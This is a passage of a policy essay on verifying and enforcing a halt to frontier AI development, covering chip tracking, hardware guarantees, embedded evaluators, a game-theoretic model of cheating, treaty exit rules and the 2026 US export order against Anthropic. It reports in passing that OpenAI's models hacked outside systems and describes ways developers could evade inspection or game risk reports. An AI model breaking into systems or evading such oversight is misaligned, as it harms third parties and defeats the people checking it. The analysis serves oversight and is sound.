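Even if Congress ordered a halt, each developer would want proof that its rivals had stopped, and the US government would want proof that Chinese developers had too. Inspectors can seek evidence from the chips a country makes or buys, the buildings and electricity it uses to run them, the computing jobs the chips carry out, and a company's employees and records.

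Buildings and electricity use are the easiest to observe. A frontier data centre takes months to build and draws hundreds of megawatts, so it is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. But observers can't tell from either what the chips inside are doing, and a smaller site can be mistaken for another kind of facility, since 5,000 AI chips need perhaps 5 to 10 megawatts, about as much as a large factory.

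### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking advanced chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors can follow them from the factory. Inspectors would start from each country's own declaration, visit the sites it lists, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments let the inspectors in.

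The count of chips has to be very accurate, because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model over ordinary connections. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips. In a country with a million chips, a 1% error in the count could hide 10,000 chips, enough for two such sites. Chips that smugglers moved before the first count are the hardest to find.

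Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signed messages with servers in known places, and a fast reply would prove it was nearby, since no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake the reply from somewhere else. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough.

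### Finding out what the chips are doing

If the parties switched off every AI chip, inspectors would have little to check beyond whether the chips stayed off. A halt that lets companies serve customers and do safety research is harder to verify, because the chips used for permitted work can also be used for forbidden work.

One approach resembles financial auditing. Each data centre keeps a log of its jobs, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours in a month. The other 5% equals 5,000 chips running all month. Whether that is too much depends on how much computing a forbidden run needs, and better training methods keep lowering that amount.

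Inspectors could confirm an entry by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to arrange. Measuring the chips' power use is less intrusive, but they doubt that it would expose a government that was trying to disguise a training run.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During pretraining, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, so that the groups could serve customers but not combine efficiently for a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment. It would probably limit RL less, because models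 spend much of their time in RL producing answers.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious idea. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could refuse connections to unauthorised chips, or save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

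Rival governments would also have to trust the processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest designing the device jointly, or having each bloc supply its own processor and locking the chip whenever the two processors disagree.

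Inspectors would have to watch production too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough testing. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance is over 99% with 5,000 compromised devices, but 1% with ten. Sampling therefore works well against a secret training cluster but badly against theft, since a thief may need to compromise only one device to copy a model out of a protected data centre. Chips without the device would still need to be registered and watched, and if a halt began soon, nearly all chips would be in this group.

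Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors could verify many kinds of agreement at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They also say that most of the methods they describe need years of development. Verifying a halt that began in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on how much physical access governments and companies were willing to give inspectors.

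### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

People inside a project know what it is for, which power meters can't show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, and arms inspectors have long used both. These methods will work less well where the state imprisons informants. They will also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

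Evaluators with employee-like access are meant to provide similar knowledge without anyone having to take such a risk. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

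Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) adds that the redactions must fall into narrow categories defined in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

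In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

When evaluators check a halt, delays to their reports matter more than redactions. Rivals need to know whether forbidden work is going on, and an evaluator such as METR could tell them that without revealing how the work is done. But if a company could hold back a report for a month, it could keep working during that month while its rivals remained halted. An agreement to halt would need to let evaluators warn the other parties immediately.

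The companies also choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters raises doubts about independence. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. That is a fair objection to a six-person review of everything Anthropic does, but checking that no large training run is under way is a smaller task, provided the evaluators can see every job on every cluster. They still couldn't see chips the company had rented under another name.

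### Why research is harder to check than training

A developer can work on better training methods with a small staff and modest experiments. Carlsmith cites an estimate that improved methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the leaders stop, a secret project that keeps improving its methods can eventually catch up using far fewer chips. The table shows how many months that would take.

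| Secret project's share of the leader's computing | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 27 | 47 |
| 1% | 33 | 53 | 93 |

These figures assume that methods keep improving at the same rate. Progress might slow during a halt, because researchers need chips for their experiments, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

A fixed limit on computing therefore becomes looser every month. To hold capability constant under the middle estimate, the parties would have to halve the limit every eight months, leaving an eighth of it after two years. Carlsmith thinks that an agreement could tighten its limits this way, and that limits on computing could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He is much less confident that they could do so for decades.

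The parties could also ban the research itself, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in their draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. But verifying that no one is doing forbidden research might require surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely frightening. He compares the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years.

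If neither side can check the other's research, each may continue its own in secret because it expects the other to do the same. The two sides would then still be competing to develop better methods, even after they had stopped competing over chips.

### The clock in "Agreements Have a Clock"

No inspection system will catch every cheat, so a halt also depends on how soon cheating would pay off. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two rival countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has learned:

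$$\text{follower's speed}=\text{own research}+\delta\times\text{capability gap}$$

Gan sets δ, the share of the gap that copying closes each month, at 10.6%. At first copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but it contributes less as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The two countries agree to a 36-month pause, in which they stop capability research and continue safety research. Each can comply or secretly continue capability research. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control of the world after AI a value of 4. The countries split the 4 equally unless one cheats successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's payoff is as follows.

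| | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and succeeds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, both would cheat. With it, inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, at a cost to each country of 27m. If they discover it before the cheat catches up, the honest country restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 from a race. The time available for this is the response window, w, and the chance that cheating goes undiscovered throughout it is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

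$$e^{-mw}\times(3.2-1.0)\le 2.5-1.0$$

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of discovery in time. But each country gains only 1.5 more from an agreement than from a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

The window starts at 12 months and shrinks, because the countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts later has more chips to do the same amount of research, so it takes less time.

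| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the agreement is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from a race, even though nobody has cheated and the gap between their best models hasn't changed. That date would be different under other assumptions.

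| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

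Gan does not calculate the result for a five-year pause, the length proposed in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but his figures suggest that it would fail on these assumptions. In a variant with a 72-month pause and slower AI progress, the agreement holds only until month 19.1. Even at half the price, monitoring requires a window of at least 3.45 months. The window shrinks to 4.45 months by month 30.6, so it would become too short well before the fifth year.

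The direction of this effect is more reliable than the dates, since Gan says that his values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also counts a country as beaten once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass it, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The time the follower takes to pass the frontier therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

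Protecting a country from cheating would take far more monitoring than deterring it. At the model's minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The threat to restart development can also fail to deter cheating. If a race is dangerous enough, the honest country would rather let the cheater win than join in, and the cheater knows this. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, the agreement can hold only between about months six and ten, after safety research has made a race survivable.

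### Chips and ideas that build up during a halt

Chips bought during a halt would also make the restart more abrupt. At Gan's rate, computing power grows 16-fold in two years. If methods kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, each chip would also become eight times as effective in that time, so a developer's first new run could use the equivalent of 128 times as much computing as its last. This is close to a worst case, because an effective halt would also slow research on methods. Even a much smaller jump could take a developer past several levels of capability before anyone had tested the first. Carlsmith lists such overhangs among the ways a halt could do harm.

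An agreement can address this by limiting chip production as well as training. If computing power stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking, and any developers who restarted would have only the machines they already had. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make the chips more easily than they could watch thousands of researchers.

That would make the halt much more expensive. Chip makers would lose sales, and businesses that wanted to use existing models would compete for a fixed supply of chips. As a compromise, Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. These could stay on sale during a halt, although they would help with reinforcement learning if their limits were too loose. No comparable limit exists for ideas, so a long halt would probably end in some jump in capabilities, however well the parties controlled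 the hardware.

### How much delay is worth having

Delay also has costs when everyone complies, because people go without whatever a safe superintelligence could do for them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these costs using only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Compared with never building it, launching now increases average life expectancy if

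$$(1-\text{risk of universal death})\times1400>40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting may be better still, if the risk is falling. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. In the simplest version of the model, with no discounting of the future, another year's delay is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe, P, falls during that year by more than

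$$\frac{1-P}{40}-\frac{1}{1400}$$

A 20% risk has to fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year, but for a 50% risk a fall of 1.2 points a year is enough, because fewer people would survive an early launch to benefit from it.

Bostrom's more detailed models let the speed of safety work vary. He expects moderate progress before the dangerous system exists, very rapid progress for some weeks or months once researchers can study the system itself, fast progress for about another year, and a slow decline after that. For many parameter settings, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than delay for a fixed time. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

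Under this advice, the halt would come when it is hardest to keep. Several rivals might be close to finishing their own systems by then, and whoever deployed first could gain the most. The advice also assumes that the developer can safely contain a system it doesn't yet trust. The July breach at Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that.

Carlsmith's rough calculation supports longer delays. He puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year (about 60 million deaths among eight billion people) and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, he argues, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, or about 1 percentage point, for someone who cares about people alive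 today. He thinks safety research could keep cutting the risk that fast for years, though maybe not for decades.

Much of the disagreement about existing people comes from using different death rates. Bostrom's 2.5% is an average over people's remaining lives, including their old age, while Carlsmith's 0.75% is the share of people who die in a year now. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, the death rate among people alive today would rise, and Bostrom's figure would become more realistic. Both figures would also need adjusting if the halt changed the danger, for example because existing AI models made biological attacks easier or helped to prevent them.

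Both thresholds can be applied to Gan's scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A joint pause of one year lowers that risk to 27%, two years to about 7%, three years to 2.3% and four years to 1.5%. The third year cuts the risk by more than four percentage points, which is enough for both Bostrom and Carlsmith. The fourth cuts it by only 0.8 points, well short of the 2.4 that Bostrom's formula requires by then, but just above the minimum implied by Carlsmith's death rate and far above the minimum he sets for humanity's survival. So both would want the pause to continue well beyond the 19 months that Gan's agreement can last.

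These risks are assumptions about a hypothetical scenario. They fall so steeply partly because Gan assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The answer depends more on how much a year of delay would reduce the real risk than on either death rate, and nobody has measured that reduction.

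Bostrom's result also depends on leaving out future generations, which he set aside for later work. He told critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered. Someone who gives weight to future generations should accept a longer delay, as Carlsmith does.

### Rules for ending a halt

The parties have to decide in advance what ends the halt, and their choice affects who will be tempted to leave early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares several rules for an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing used to train a model. He finds that earlier arms and environmental treaties offer little guidance. Those he examined mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave, and none specified what would show that the treaty had achieved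 its purpose.

His ratings for some of the rules are below. Accuracy means how well the rule tracks the real danger, and sovereignty means how much freedom it leaves each state.

| The halt ends or loosens when | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety work has made enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
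| AI has stopped causing incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for a halt makes it easier for doubters to sign, since they know the most they can lose. The START treaty on nuclear weapons had a term of 15 years, with an option to extend it by five. But the halt ends on that date even if no one has made AI safer, and developers who don't expect a renewal can spend the last months preparing to restart. Knowing the date also tempts each party to resume work just before the others.

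Gan's model shows an effect in the opposite direction. A follower that started cheating in about the last four months of his 36-month pause could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. By the same reasoning, a first pause of less than 12 months would keep the leader ahead even without monitoring. Short, renewable terms therefore suit a leader worried about being overtaken. But they don't protect the follower from a leader that cheats, and each renewal gives every party a chance to leave without breaking a promise.

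A safety milestone gives developers a reason to stay in the halt and work on safety, because they can resume once they reach it. This kind of condition fits the purpose of a halt best, but researchers don't yet know how to define it well. Finke considers mathematical proof that a system is safe, a complete explanation of how a model works internally, and resistance to people who try to make it misbehave. He cites a test of the last kind in which no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases over a combined 3,000 hours. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A halt that depended on the first result would have ended too soon. A developer that sees no prospect of passing also has less reason to stay than one that is close, and every developer has an incentive to train its models to pass the test.

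A halt could last until scientists broadly agree that development can safely resume, which avoids tying the decision to a single test. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets this condition and also requires public support. Finke imagines a council of experts that must give its approval before the parties resume, and he expects some governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty. Governments become more tempted to leave over time, because they can't tell when the halt will end and the decision belongs to others. Carlsmith cautions against requiring formal proof or near-complete agreement, since other dangers accumulate during the wait.

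Both rules require someone to judge whether the next model is safe, which may mean examining its maker's secrets. Carlsmith points out that if the reviewers include people from a rival country, the leader will expect its methods to leak to that country, where any secret project would benefit from them. The leader may therefore prefer to leave the agreement rather than submit its work for review.

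In a stepwise release, the parties raise the computing limit a little at a time as they meet each condition. Carlsmith favours something similar, with safety standards that continue to apply at every new level. Because the next increase is always near, a state that leaves gives up computing power it could soon have used legally. Smaller steps also release the accumulated chips and ideas gradually. But better methods get more capability from the same computing power, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. Only then could they choose when to let it rise.

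A rule based on incidents would give opponents of resumption a reason to stage one. Finke also doubts that a period without incidents under the limits would show that lifting them is safe.

A state may want to leave before the halt ends. Many arms treaties let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002, and North Korea invoked one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members dispute that its withdrawal was valid. A legal way out makes it easier for a state to leave openly but gives it less reason to cheat secretly. If the departing state gives the required notice, the others can prepare to resume development on the same day, so it gains no head start.

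Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Overall, Gan recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for loosening the limits. Those conditions would have to cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, and it lets doubtful governments sign without accepting an unknown standard. It also leaves governments without an agreed standard when, on his assumptions, the agreement would first come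 under strain.

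## When a company refuses: what a government can compel

A developer that never signs an agreement to halt isn't bound by it. Its competitors can't fine it, search its offices or switch off its data centres, but a national government can. A government can also order every developer on its territory to stop on the same day, so that none has to fear losing ground to a domestic rival. Companies that obey such an order don't need an agreement among themselves, which might break antitrust law. This is largely why laboratory staff appealed to Washington in July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that the laboratories want the government to back rules that apply the same terms to everyone at once.

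The penalty for refusing has to be large enough, though. Take the earlier example, in which winning is worth twice as much to a developer as sharing, and a shared outcome counts as 1. If its rival halts, the developer gets 1.00 by carrying on and 0.90 by halting. If its rival carries on, the developer gets 0.50 by carrying on and 0 by halting. An expected penalty (its size times the chance of having to pay it) of more than 0.10 will therefore make the developer stop as long as its rival does, and one of more than 0.50 will make it stop whatever its rival does. Since 1 stands here for a share in the whole future after superintelligence, an ordinary fine is far too small, but dissolving the company or imprisoning its managers might be enough.

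A government can also stop a company that sees no danger, which no voluntary agreement can do. But everyone then depends on the judgment of one set of officials, who may be wrong or show favouritism.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government has once forced a frontier developer to withdraw its best models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. On 10 June Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the reviews should be compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees.

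News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

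The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

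On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he mentioned that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing such models. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

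### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that foreign military intelligence might use. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared such use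 in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns users in certain countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including those from allied states. Using a model over the internet also probably doesn't count as receiving an export, because the user gets only an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

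The department could reply that foreign laboratories can distil a model from its answers, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to reconcile with how the rules treat ordinary software. A company may give a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

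No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Stopping a release is easier than stopping training

The episode suggests that a government can stop a release within hours, even on weak legal grounds. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but complied the same evening, presumably because its managers could have been prosecuted if the company had openly defied the order while fighting it.

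The order did not stop Anthropic from training models. Export controls apply when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, and an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. Anthropic could have worked on Fable's successor throughout the 19 days, though perhaps a little more slowly, because its foreign employees had lost access to its two best models. Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights would have a stronger legal basis, and such a control could keep foreign researchers out of the work for as long as it lasted. That would slow any laboratory that relies on them, but it would also exclude foreign safety researchers.

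Anthropic's competitors were also free to continue. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Ordering one company to stop delays frontier development no longer than if that company had stopped voluntarily, and it leaves unused the government's main advantage, the power to stop all of them.

People disagree about whether a president could order a general halt without a new law. The AI Futures Project, which argues in *How to pace the US frontier* for starting with domestic rules before an international deal, thinks the government could already make American companies pace development with "essentially no further preparation". One reader replied that no law lets anyone do this. The events of June 2026 give some support to both views. They showed that officials can act first and find a legal theory later, but the theory they found covers only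 exports.

Even a new law would face constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. Because research papers are clearly speech, a government that made developers stop publishing related research during a pause, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, would have to justify censoring papers before publication, which American courts rarely allow. An order to leave chips idle seems easier to defend.

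### Six ways to restrain a developer

The table sets the June order beside the other instruments in use or on offer in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What sets it off | Could it stop a company that objects? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | One named company | Officials see a risk of foreign military use | It can stop release but not training | Lifted on 30 June; officials could send another |
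| Pre-release framework | Nobody, formally | A developer submits a model | It can delay release, backed by the threat of a letter | In use but unpublished |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, morally | Nothing | No | Signed on 29 September |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier developers, if Congress adopts them | Mainly the arrival of a new frontier model | They could slow it | An outline for legislation |
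| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone under American law | Its passage, or a system with a banned trait | Yes, including training | Introduced in September |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Five named companies | A court order | Yes, if the plaintiffs win | Filed on 12 November |

### The voluntary framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Officials finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework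 covers as an open question.

In practice, companies find it hard to refuse the government. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Altman had planned an open launch. The administration approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier had served as a threat to other companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, did little to dispute this when asked in Congress about laboratories that might not come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global,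 2026).

This could hold back the next release from every American laboratory, one at a time, but it couldn't prevent a laboratory from training the model and using it internally. The order also provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a compulsory halt would need something like that as its trigger.

The larger worry is that nobody checks the officials. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and said that no such review was necessary. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick what evidence he relied on, what would get the order lifted, and whether he had judged other developers by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and Defense Secretary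 Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested.

Favouritism of this kind would be unfair and would wreck a halt. If officials can stop a company without giving reasons, they can also exempt one, and a single exempt company near the frontier is enough to produce the next advance. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a remedy from older export controls on encryption and computing hardware. The government published the thresholds, so that companies knew when the rules applied, and kept its assessment methods classified. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

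### The White House Accord and the case against a slowdown

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Accord has four layers of control that, unlike the framework, cover training as well as release: the company's own monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies also agreed to make sure their models don't break into other systems. But the board committee must ensure that the company fixes what the auditors find, so the company makes the final decision, and there is no penalty for ignoring an auditor.

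Amodei called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it makes self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's safety failures.

The administration's main reason for not going further is that large-scale regulation could harm the country's ability to compete with China. Trump also says AI will outdo the Industrial Revolution, and on the day of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" it. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

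Faith in self-policing is the weakest of these arguments. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The administration's actions in June also undercut it, because officials would not have ordered a company to withdraw a model if they trusted the company to judge it. The economic argument is more serious because a halt would delay real benefits, but it is a better argument for keeping a halt short than for not having one.

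### Who should write the rules

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for the legal force that the Accord lacks. He wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (the reason for his waiting period), and pacing the frontier. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

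thezvi agrees with both of those points but doubts the first two principles would have much effect. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another for its own use. The waiting period would do more, because it doesn't depend on a report or a test.

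A deeper objection is that Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the laboratories his proposed laws would govern. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its own regulation, and large companies can use it to burden smaller rivals. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't set the pace, because commercial ambition will win whenever it conflicts with his sincere beliefs. He argues that Amodei has only asked for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Anthropic can also revise its proposals when they get in its way.

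Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can do their job without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are heavy. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply to join them, and one whose salary comes from the industry's investors also has reason to be lenient. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He would rather see existing regulators enforce the law more aggressively.

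The point about evaluators is convincing. The broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, was fairer in September than it is now, since in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution". Each proposal can also be judged by how much it would burden its author. Compulsory evaluators would burden Anthropic little, because it already has them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most, and in December that was Anthropic.

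OpenAI's proposal does worse on this test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposed framework, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The evaluators couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed a deadline. The rule would therefore restrain developers less if Congress funded too few staff to finish the evaluations on time.

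### A bill that would stop everything

By contrast, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would stop development of advanced AI when it became law and keep it stopped until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. If the department took two years to set these up, the halt would last two years.

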